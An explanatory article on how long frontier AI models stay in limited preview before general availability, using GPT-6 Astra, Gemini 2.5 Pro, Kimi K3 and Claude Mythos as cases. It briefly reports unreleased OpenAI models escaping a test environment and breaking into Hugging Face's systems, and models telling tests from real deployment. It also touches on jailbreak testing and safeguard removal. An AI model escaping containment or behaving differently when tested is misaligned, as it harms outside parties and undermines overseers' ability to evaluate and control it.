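# The shrinking interval between limited preview and general availability of frontier AI models

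## How a new AI model reaches the public

The preview interval of an AI model is the number of days between the first announcement that some outsiders can use it and the day when anyone can. The term applies mostly to frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2019 the American company OpenAI spread the release of its text generator GPT-2 over nine months. By 2025 most developers opened a new model to the public on the day they announced it. In 2026 some of them went back to limited previews, which lasted from a few days to about two months. Developers have delayed public access because they feared misuse, had too few computers to serve everyone or wanted publicity, and more recently because the US government asked them to.

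### From training to free access

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Training adjusts the numbers. The main run can take months on thousands of specialised chips, and the developer then trains the model further, for instance to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements increasingly come from this later work, so a model can keep changing for some time after its main training ends. The training-to-release lag is the time from the end of main training to the first public release, and the public can't see most of what happens during it.

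GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through most of the usual stages. OpenAI's own staff used it first. A model that writes and runs code inside a company can do damage there before any customer uses it. OpenAI's safety overview of the model describes an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as its developer intends) that could block internal use. The company also isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved copies and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning.

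OpenAI then brought in external testers. They and the company's own staff tried to jailbreak the model, that is, to get around its safeguards with cleverly written prompts, and the company worked on the weaknesses they found. Such testers usually work in private and under a deadline. The evaluation window is the time they have before launch. It is separate from the preview interval, which starts only when the developer announces that outsiders have access.

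OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model was "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations", and paying users would get it "over the coming days". An AFP story in Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, described the first group as select cybersecurity and enterprise customers.

A day after the announcement, the model began to reach Business customers and Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's chief executive apologised to the many other paying users who were still waiting, and the company reset their usage limits as compensation (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*). Subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan began to get the model after that. The preview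 ended on 4 September or some days later, depending on the rule used to date it.

Free users usually get access last, if they get it at all. When OpenAI announced the launch of GPT-6 Astra, it promised the model to four kinds of paying ChatGPT customer and to software developers, but did not mention free accounts. AI companies often give free users a smaller model, or a small daily allowance of the best one, because every answer costs money to compute.

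### Chat products, programming interfaces and weights

People reach a model through one of three channels. The most familiar is a chat product, a website or app where a person types a request and reads the reply. A programming interface, or API, lets another company's software send text to the model and get text back, usually for a fee based on the amount of text. The makers of Devin, an AI system that writes software, were building GPT-6 Astra into their product on launch day, according to a testimonial in OpenAI's announcement. Such arrangements can extend a preview for a few organisations to people the model's developer didn't choose.

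An API also lets outsiders study a model more closely than a chat window does. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gave the example of EleutherAI, a research collective whose testing software helped to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. The developer still keeps considerable control, because it can log each user's requests, limit their number and close accounts.

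Finally, a developer can publish the model's weights for download. Weights capture what a model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, so anyone who has them can reuse, modify or adapt the model. However, the largest models need far more computing power to run than a home computer has. Publishing the weights also doesn't make a model fully open, because the developer may still withhold the training data and the training code.

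The release channel determines whether a developer can withdraw a model after release. Chat products and APIs both use a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer owns or rents. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can change the model, restrict it or switch it off for all users at once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists this as an advantage of starting with a restricted API, since the developer can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption if a problem turns up.

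Developers have no such option once they publish a model's weights, because deleting the original does not affect the copies on other people's machines. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can alter the weights, host them elsewhere or pass them on without the developer seeing it. They can also remove safeguards such as content filters. A developer that wants to learn from a small group before publishing the weights therefore has to do so while the model is still hosted. Gipiškis and colleagues described a sequence in which trusted partners or the public first use the model through an API while the developer looks for dangerous features and perhaps trains the model further. The developer then releases the weights only if it is confident that the risk is small. A technical specialist interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public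 Goods* (2026) similarly proposed releasing research papers first, then the API, and finally the weights.

A leak can disrupt a planned release. In 2022 the British company Stability AI gave people access to a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days. Leaks become more likely and harder to trace as more people hold copies of a model's weights.

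Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo what people did with it while it was available, and it achieves less when a nearly as capable model is free to download. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge about biological threats. This was one test in one field, but developers were especially cautious about that field.

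### The vocabulary of early access

A limited preview is any period when only people or organisations the developer has chosen or admitted can use a model. Trusted testers are outsiders the developer picks, often for their expertise or because they are already customers. With a waitlist, people apply and the developer admits them in batches.

"Research preview" means that a product is unfinished, but the label does not by itself indicate who may use it. In November 2022, OpenAI applied it to the first version of ChatGPT, which anyone could sign up for. "Beta" is an older software term for a version that users try before the developer considers it finished. Anyone can join an open beta, while a closed beta is limited to invited users.

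A model becomes generally available when anyone in the market the developer serves can use it, free or at a listed price, without the developer selecting them. A model that costs $100 a month can therefore be generally available, while a free one with a waitlist is not. If the developer announces a model and makes it generally available on the same day, the release is a same-day launch and has no preview interval.

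### Solaiman's scale

Researchers take much of their vocabulary for discussing these choices from the same 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. She looked at generative systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them in six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Solaiman's examples |
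|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access; the developer may not even announce that the system exists | Gopher, Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps | GPT-2, Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | A chat window or web page on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Access for other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
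| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can audit and study it, and the less control its developer has over what people do with it. Solaiman did not recommend one level of openness for every system. She argued that closed systems concentrate power in the few companies that can afford to build them, while open ones are easier to misuse. She found that language models had tended to become more closed after GPT-2, especially large models from large companies.

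Solaiman treated who gets access to a model as a separate question from which channel it is released through. A developer can gate a chat product, an API or a download by admitting some people and refusing others. People who weren't admitted can still get access, since users share passwords and screens. Gates on downloads are the least reliable because people can send each other the files. Solaiman still thought gates were worth having as a barrier. When measuring previews, the number of people a developer admits may therefore be lower than the number who use the model.

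Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because the other five levels describe what outsiders can do with a system at a given moment, while a staged release moves a system from one level, or one group of users, to another. DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator, for example, began as a hosted product and became available through the company's API seven months later. Solaiman sorted systems by their original method of release, so GPT-2 counts as staged although anyone can now download it. Her scale therefore records that a developer released a system in steps, but not how long each step took.

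She described the time between release stages as a period for work that reduces risk, such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. She found no standard length for it, but wrote that substantial research into a system's effects on society generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. By that measure, a one-day preview, like the one the first GPT-6 Astra subscribers waited through, is too short for such research.

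The scale is still in use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses it alongside structured access, Toby Shevlane's term for offering a model only through an interface that lets the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. The paper criticizes both for leaving the decision to the developer, and proposes that regulators decide who gets which tier of access.

### Why the interval matters

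During a preview, a few hundred customers can find a fault before a much larger group encounters it, such as a way around the safeguards or a tendency to take actions that nobody asked for. The developer can then repair the model or delay its release while the harm is still small. Gipiškis and colleagues argued more generally that gradual release allows more time to look for weaknesses and limits the damage from the ones that people find.

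Opening a model to free users as well as paying ones can multiply its audience by about twelve, since about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (December 2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese recap of its September developer conference, puts ChatGPT's total at 1.2 billion users. The number of people is probably somewhat lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* noted.

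A short preview can miss a rare fault that would appear often after general release. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault appears in one conversation in a million, and that a preview has 1,000 users who each hold ten conversations a day. The chance that at least one of them meets the fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of the fault in one conversation and *n* is the number of conversations. That chance is about 7% after a week, or 70,000 conversations, and about 59% after ninety days. If 1.2 billion people then each held one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 1,200 times a week.

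The calculation assumes that preview users behave like the public, which they may not. Security specialists trying to break a model will find some faults much faster, while office workers using it for spreadsheets may never encounter them. Someone also has to recognise and report the fault, and the developer has to be willing to act on the report.

Private testing before launch cannot fully replace use by preview customers. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, which means a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until release. Preview customers bring real work to the model, so their use is harder to mistake for a test.

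## What counts as the preview interval

OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September 2026 and to paying subscribers a day later. Free users still did not have it at the end of October. The preview therefore lasted one day, a few days or more than eight weeks, depending on which group's access we count as the end. We can compare previews from different years only if we apply the same rule to all of them.

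The preview interval starts when a developer announces outside access to a model and ends when the same model becomes generally available. Both events need an exact date. Several other waiting times are easy to confuse with this interval.

### Other waiting times

The evaluation window usually ends before the preview interval begins. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users*, reported that the design company Canva was among the users who had Astra before the launch. According to Canva's head of AI products, the model worked through the company's whole codebase of more than 80 million lines, and wrote and analysed more than 1,000 queries against its data warehouse. This trial, though substantial, falls outside Astra's preview interval.

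The training-to-release lag is longer than the preview interval and covers more of the work done before release. OpenAI's own staff had Astra for weeks before the launch. The company also delayed the release to add safeguards after an incident in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported a delay of unspecified length, while Free Press Journal put it at several weeks. The internal use and the delay both came before 3 September. The preview interval alone is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a developer tested a model, because a one-day preview can follow weeks of safety work and a long preview may follow very little.

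The time between successive models measures how fast a company replaces its products. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Sol appears on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a gap of seven days. Gaps like this don't prove that developers rush models out, although people sometimes cite them as proof. A company could release a new model every week and still give each one a month of limited preview by running several previews at once.

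### Choosing the dates

A developer may announce a model before any outsider can use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but the model had not yet launched. Counting from that announcement would add two days to Astra's preview. It would also let a company lengthen its reported previews just by announcing models earlier.

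The interval starts at the public announcement of access, because that date is available for nearly every model. The date the first outside user got access would be a better starting point in principle, since outsiders can begin to find faults then, but developers rarely publish it and most early users sign confidentiality agreements. Mitchell's report, for example, says that Canva had access before the launch but not how long before. The interval therefore understates how long some outsiders had the model.

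There are three obvious candidates for the end date: the day paying users get the model, the day developers get it through the API, and the day free users get it. Free access works badly because many models never reach free accounts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Jordan News' *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus* reports that free users instead received GPT-5.6 Luna, a lighter model from the same family, about a month after Sol's launch. If free access ended the preview, Sol would never have left it, even though any paying subscriber could use it.

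Choosing between subscribers and developers is harder, because the two groups often get a model at different times. GPT-4 is a well-known example: in March 2023 it was open to ChatGPT subscribers at once, while developers had to join a waitlist. The rule here is that the first channel to open to everyone ends the preview. If *A* is the date of announced access and *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on are the dates when each channel opens to anyone, then

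preview interval = min(*G*₁, *G*₂, …) − *A*

in days. A same-day launch gives zero. If no channel has opened yet, the only available figure is a minimum, the number of days since *A*. Where chosen developers have the API while others queue for it, as with GPT-4, the API also has a preview of its own, which is worth recording next to the main figure.

The argument for using the first open channel as the end date is that the developer no longer chooses who uses the model once anyone can buy access. However, price also limits the number of users. A $100 subscription lets in far fewer people than a free website does, so a developer that opens the expensive plan first is still widening access in steps. The dates for cheaper plans and free access therefore matter too, at least for estimating how many people a fault could reach.

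Developers' labels do not reliably show who could use a product, so access has to be checked separately. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, tags a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet as "GA", for general availability. On the date of that entry, 13 November 2026, the feature was still rolling out gradually, and only to adult Pro subscribers in the United States with an eligible American card. Google's labels, by contrast, have understated availability, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, discussed below.

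Release dates can also differ by region. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It uses the American release as the baseline and records whether models came out later, or not at all, in the European Union and the United Kingdom. It treats web apps and APIs separately because their dates can differ. Claude 3 Opus, for example, reached web-app users in the EU 71 days after those in America, but its API opened in both places at once. The report also separates public releases from trusted-access programmes, in which only selected organisations get a model.

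Both habits carry over to measuring previews. A regional delay does not count as a limited preview, because it excludes everyone outside the market the developer currently serves rather than selecting individuals within it. The preview interval therefore ends when the model opens to everyone in the first market, and a later European release date is recorded separately. The dataset contains 375 releases to classify over eight years, or about one every eight days across the four companies.

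Names are an unreliable guide to what counts as the "same model" in the definition. OpenAI sells Astra as "GPT-6 Pro" in the ordinary chat window, while the GPT-5.6 Sol in the chat window differs slightly from the one in the API, according to a footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement. For this purpose, a retrained successor counts as a new model, but a model with small updates or added safeguards does not. So when a developer previews one model and then makes another generally available, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the first model's interval has no end date.

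### GPT-6 Astra, counted several ways

Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the first organisations to get Astra belonged to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. This annoyed Pro subscribers, who were used to having new models on launch day. On 4 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he hoped people could use the model over the weekend but that he could not promise it.

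It came sooner than that. Pro subscribers began to get access the same day, and the head of OpenAI's Codex product wrote that the rollout had also reached the $20 Plus plan, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. IT之家's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱* (2026), a Chinese news story published at 8:47 a.m. Beijing time on 5 September and updated 45 minutes later, reported that Altman had already announced access for all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. When the story appeared, it was still early evening on 4 September in California. A reader in Beijing could reasonably date the opening to 5 September, so measuring previews this short requires a fixed time zone, and the developer's own is the natural choice.

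Not every account had the model that evening. On 7 September Jordan News still described the Plus rollout as gradual, but by then Free Press Journal was reporting that Astra was available in the API and to everyone on the plans Altman had named. The table counts the days from 3 September.

| Event that ends the count | Date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Pro subscribers begin to get access | 4 September | 1 |
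| Altman announces access for all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users | 4 September | 1 |
| Free Press Journal reports that all of these users have it, and that the API is open | by 7 September | at most 4 |
| Plus subscribers get Astra in the ordinary chat window | not by 7 October | more than 34 |
| Free users get Astra | not by 30 October | more than 57 |

By the rule above, Astra's preview interval was one day. Counting until the last Plus account got access would make it up to four days. That difference is large relative to one day but would hardly matter for a preview of several months.

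The last two rows of the table may never get an end date. ChatGPT now has three parts: Chat for conversation, Work for long tasks the model does by itself, and Codex for writing software. Plus subscribers got Astra only in Work and Codex. On 7 October, OpenAI brought the GPT-6 family to Chat and gave Plus subscribers GPT-6 Sol. Users of the free plan and of Go, a cheaper paid plan, were to get GPT-6 Luna from the next day. OpenAI seems to have meant Astra to stay a premium model, so describing free users as waiting in a preview makes little sense.

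Some details of the rollout make the definition harder to apply. Enterprise customers were entitled to use Astra, but OpenAI left it off by default. Employees had no access until their company's administrator enabled it, though that decision was the employer's and not OpenAI's. OpenAI had also stopped selling its $200 Pro plan to new customers at some point before late September, and reopened it only on 29 September. A plan closed to new customers cannot make a model generally available, even if existing subscribers can use it, so it is safer to base the end date on Plus, which opened on the same day.

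OpenAI's release notes don't record the day Astra became generally available. The entry for 3 September describes the model as "not yet generally available", and the next mention, on 9 September, implies that ordinary subscribers can already use it. Dating the launch from these notes alone could put the end of the preview up to five days late.

OpenAI did count the days each customer waited, since it set compensation at one usage reset per day without Astra. Buying credits did not move anyone up the queue.

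An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the limited start would allow the company to add computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". OpenAI's account of the model's cybersecurity risk suggests a second reason, and Notebookcheck treated the Critical rating as the main one. But the safeguards that followed from the rating stayed in place after the preview. The version that subscribers received refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working exploit for a known flaw, and OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction only for approved defenders. Since the refusals applied on both 3 and 4 September, a wish to keep those abilities from the public does not easily explain the one-day wait.

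The public got the same underlying Astra model as the approved defenders, but with different safeguards. Under the definition, Astra therefore became generally available on 4 September, although its most dangerous abilities stayed in a restricted programme with no announced end. A single figure for the preview interval omits this continuing restriction, which may be more important than the interval for a model of this kind.

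### ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K3

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022, it said it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses, which is also the purpose of a limited preview. But anyone could sign up from the first day, so the preview interval is zero. In the following weeks the site often turned people away because it was full. This did not make it a limited preview, because OpenAI did not choose whom to turn away, and they could try again an hour later. The model became available in the API on 1 March 2023, so the interval would be 91 days if API access were the end point.

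Gemini 2.5 Pro is a harder case because Google kept a pre-release label on it for months. Google released the model as "experimental" on 25 March 2025. Paying subscribers to the Gemini app could use it immediately, as could anyone with a Google account through AI Studio, a free website for developers. Free users of the app got access within days. Google declared the model generally available on 17 June, 84 days after the first release.

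The interval under the rule is zero, because AI Studio was open to everyone from the first day. Counting by the label gives 84 days. A figure of 12 days can also be defended, because Google replaced the model with updated versions during the spring, and the one it declared generally available in June had been released on 5 June. The label did affect what business customers could expect. Cloud companies usually promise stable behaviour and support only for generally available products, so a bank might have had good reason to wait until June even though its staff could try the model in March.

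The label also affected the safety documentation. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, it did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and limits. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would come with general availability. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the public gained access. Critics objected that people were already using the model at scale, and the dates support them. If documentation is meant to inform users, it should be available when they get access.

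The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to the public on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. The preview interval is again zero, because users did not have to be selected to use the hosted version. The eleven days do not count as a preview of the weights either, since Moonshot had not announced that any selected group could download them early. They are better described as a lag between two release channels. Moonshot could change or withdraw the model for everyone only until it published the weights.

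Which of the two dates matters depends on what a person wants to do with the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of when developers should release weights, distinguishes the publication of a model from the point when someone can use it effectively. In a staged or compute-intensive release (the paper's example is Kimi K3), effective access begins when a user has both the model and whatever else is needed to run it. In the paper's notation, user *i* gains the capability at the earlier of *T*ᵢ, the time when they obtain an adequate substitute elsewhere, and *ℓ*ᵢ, the delay between publication of the weights and when they can use them.

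A student with a laptop could run only the hosted version, so the date that mattered to them was 16 July. A hospital that must keep patient data on its own machines had to wait for the weights, and then perhaps some weeks more to set up the hardware. Someone who wanted to strip out the safeguards also had to wait until at least 27 July. Commey's approach describes these users' situations better than a single date does, but it cannot replace a single date for comparing launches because nobody publishes *ℓ*ᵢ for each kind of user.

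### When legal duties begin

Legislators have also had to choose a date, because a developer's duties to publish and report are tied to it. Under the laws discussed here, those duties can start before general availability.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the act, a developer deploys such a model by making it available to "a third party" for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so giving access to one outside customer is enough. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so private testing before a launch does not count as deployment.

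A developer must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. For Astra, whose training run was OpenAI's largest "by far", the report was due by 3 September, when the first Daybreak organisations got the model for their own work, rather than a day later, when subscribers got access.

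Canva's earlier access shows where the definition could cause disputes. If Canva was mainly evaluating Astra, OpenAI had not yet deployed it. But Canva also had the model recommend improvements to its actual products, which looks much like ordinary use. A customer's trial nearly always mixes evaluation with use, and the word "primary" leaves room for argument about which was the main purpose. A developer that wanted more time could call a long limited preview an evaluation, though this would be hard to defend if the participants were paying for the service and relying on the results.

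New York's RAISE Act began with a broader definition. In the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, to deploy meant "to use a frontier model" or to make it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties", with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer's own use could therefore count as deployment. Under that definition, OpenAI's Astra might have been deployed weeks before its launch. According to OpenAI, its staff already had the model by then, and its marketing and developer teams used it to cut three hours of footage into a promotional video, which is neither training nor evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, under which a developer's own use is not deployment. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

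In the European Union, the key event is "placing on the market", which Article 3 of the AI Act defines as "the first making available" of a system or general-purpose model on the Union market. Making it available means supplying it "for distribution or use" there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. A preview for a handful of selected customers also qualifies if at least one of them is in the EU. A preview confined to American companies generally does not, so it can start a developer's duties in California before most of its European ones.

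The European act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. However, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will, because the act presumes that models trained with that much computation pose systemic risks. For a large model, this duty may arise in the middle of training, months before anyone outside the company has heard of the model.

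None of these definitions depends on what a developer calls its release. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, and if Gemini 2.5 Pro's training exceeded the Californian threshold, Google would have had to publish its report on 25 March despite the "experimental" label, about three weeks before the model card appeared. Google has not disclosed whether the training exceeded that threshold.

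## Telling safety, capacity and marketing reasons apart

OpenAI attributed Astra's one-day preview to a shortage of computing capacity, while some reporters attributed it to the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity. Many limited previews lead to similar disputes, and the reason for a preview affects what outsiders can expect from it. A developer holding a model back for safety should come out of the preview with a test result or a better safeguard, but if the developer is only short of servers, the public release may be no safer than the version its first customers had.

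The condition for ending a preview is a better clue to the reason for it than its length, since a developer could need the same two weeks to repair a filter or to install more chips.

### Three definitions

A preview limited for safety reasons ends when a finding about harm or about a safeguard allows wider release. A developer might open a model after testers have failed to get dangerous instructions out of it, or after a new filter has blocked the attacks they found. A preview limited by capacity ends when the developer can serve more users, which can happen because it has bought more chips or made a version of the model that needs fewer. A preview limited for marketing reasons is meant to attract attention, create scarcity or establish an early claim against rivals. It ends when restricting access no longer does any of these, for example because a competitor has released something better.

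The definitions depend on the developer's reasons, whether or not the reasons were sound. A company that wrongly believes its model is dangerous, and holds it back until a filter is ready, is still practising safety staging. Proving that the danger was exaggerated shows that the preview was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the company had a hidden commercial motive.

### Three thought experiments

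If the developer suddenly had unlimited free servers, it would immediately end a preview that it had kept limited only for lack of capacity. It would continue a preview kept limited for safety, because the extra servers would only let more people misuse the model.

If the developer had perfect safeguards, which stopped every harmful use and no harmless one, but the same servers, a preview limited for safety reasons would end. One limited for capacity reasons would continue because the developer still couldn't serve everyone.

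Finally, suppose journalists, investors and rivals never learned that the preview existed. A preview meant to attract attention would then serve no purpose, so the developer would either make the model generally available or end the preview. Previews run for safety or capacity reasons would continue as before.

| Reason for the preview | Unlimited servers | Perfect safeguards | No publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
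| Safety only | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| Capacity only | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Marketing only | Continues | Continues | Ends |
| Safety and capacity, each enough alone | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Safety and capacity, enough only together | Ends | Ends | Continues |

The last two rows describe mixed motives. To see how they differ, let *B* be what the developer gains by opening the model today and *R* the harm it expects from doing so. Let *K* be the cost of serving everyone, including slower service for existing customers, and *M* the value of the attention that the restriction brings. The developer keeps the preview going as long as

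*R* + *K* + *M* > *B*.

Suppose *B* is 10 and *M* is zero. If *R* and *K* are both 12, either one would justify the preview by itself. Unlimited servers would reduce *K* to zero, but *R* would still be larger than *B*. Perfect safeguards would likewise remove *R* and leave *K* at 12. If *R* and *K* are both 6, removing either one ends the preview, because the other is smaller than *B*.

When safety concerns and limited capacity would each be enough to keep a model in preview, people who disagree about the "real" reason can both be right. Critics may be right that the developer couldn't have served the public, and the developer may be right that it would have held the model back anyway. The preview then lasts until both the safeguards and the capacity are ready. A developer that mentions only one of these reasons may mislead people about how long they will wait, even though it has said nothing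 false.

A result of "continues" in all three experiments doesn't prove that a developer had mixed motives, because a preview held at a government's request would give the same result.

### Ranking the evidence

Nobody can run these experiments, so outsiders have to infer the answers from what developers do and publish. A fact helps separate two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Heavy press coverage of a preview, for instance, is weak evidence of a marketing motive, because journalists would also cover a model that really was dangerous.

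The best evidence of a developer's reason for limiting access is a condition for wider access that it published in advance. If a company commits to opening a model once a particular filter passes a particular test, outsiders can check whether it did so, and the company can't easily change its explanation. A vague condition, such as a promise to release a model "when it is safe", is much weaker evidence because it lets the developer pick almost any day.

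The choice of participants is the next best guide to a developer's reason for a limited preview, because admitting the wrong people works against the developer's aim. For a safety preview, a developer should choose people who can find or repair the harm, even if some of them are poor customers. A developer that is only short of servers has no reason to prefer security engineers to anyone else who will pay, and one that wants attention would favour people with large audiences. These groups overlap, since a big software company may be a good tester, a rich customer and a famous name.

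Changes during the preview rank third. New filters and test results point to safety, while new data centres or a more efficient version of the model point to capacity. If the developer makes the model generally available without any such change, marketing becomes a more likely explanation. But developers improve their models and buy chips all the time, so several things usually change at once, and any of them might have led to the wider release.

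Prices and usage limits are good evidence that computing power is scarce, but poor evidence of a company's motive for limiting access. A company short of computing power can raise its price until demand fits its capacity, or cap each customer's usage. It can do this with a model it also considers dangerous, so a high price doesn't count against a safety motive. A high price may not indicate scarcity either, if customers are simply willing to pay it.

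Statements by interested parties deserve the least weight. The developer wants to look responsible, its rivals want it to look weak, and a government that uses the model wants to keep its own access. A statement deserves more weight if it goes against the speaker's interest or was made before the dispute began.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had mistakenly left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in a data store that anyone could search. This was how the public first heard of the model. A spokesperson confirmed that "early access customers" were already trying it.

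Anthropic officially announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. On its page *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. It had also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

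In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general availability "largely due to" the model's capabilities. In testing, Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it.

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic adds that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic therefore held back a model that its own rules would have let it sell, which suggests real concern. But the footnote can also count against the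 company, because the preview wasn't required by any rule and so had no set condition for ending.

Anthropic published a condition for wider release, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in his blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but it hoped to offer models of the same class to all its users eventually. It first needed "to make progress" on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it would try these out on an upcoming model in its less capable Opus line. This condition ties the staged release to safety, and outsiders could watch for the trial on Opus, but only Anthropic could judge how much progress was enough.

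The choice of partners mostly fits the preview's stated purpose. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, described them as a limited number of companies able and willing to pay a lot. That is true of Apple and JPMorganChase, but less obviously of the Linux Foundation and other maintainers of free software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of some 50 organisations, and another $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. A company that mainly wanted to sell a scarce product to rich customers would be unlikely to forbid them to use it for ordinary programming.

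On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was expanding access to around 200 organisations. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. A week earlier, when it introduced Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that it would soon release Mythos-class models to all customers, but that these models first needed stronger cybersecurity safeguards.

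### The release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Glasswing. On the same day it gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

Those safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. The same happens with apparent attempts at distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing one. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch. The company had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

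All this fits the condition from April. In an interview for *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn also said the company was releasing the model because it felt "more confident" in its guardrails. Nolan noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to put its best product on sale, so the filing makes it less likely that the safeguards alone explain the June date. It is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic restricted the model in April.

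Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens. That was 60% less than Mythos Preview, which had cost $25 and $125, but twice as much as Opus 4.8.

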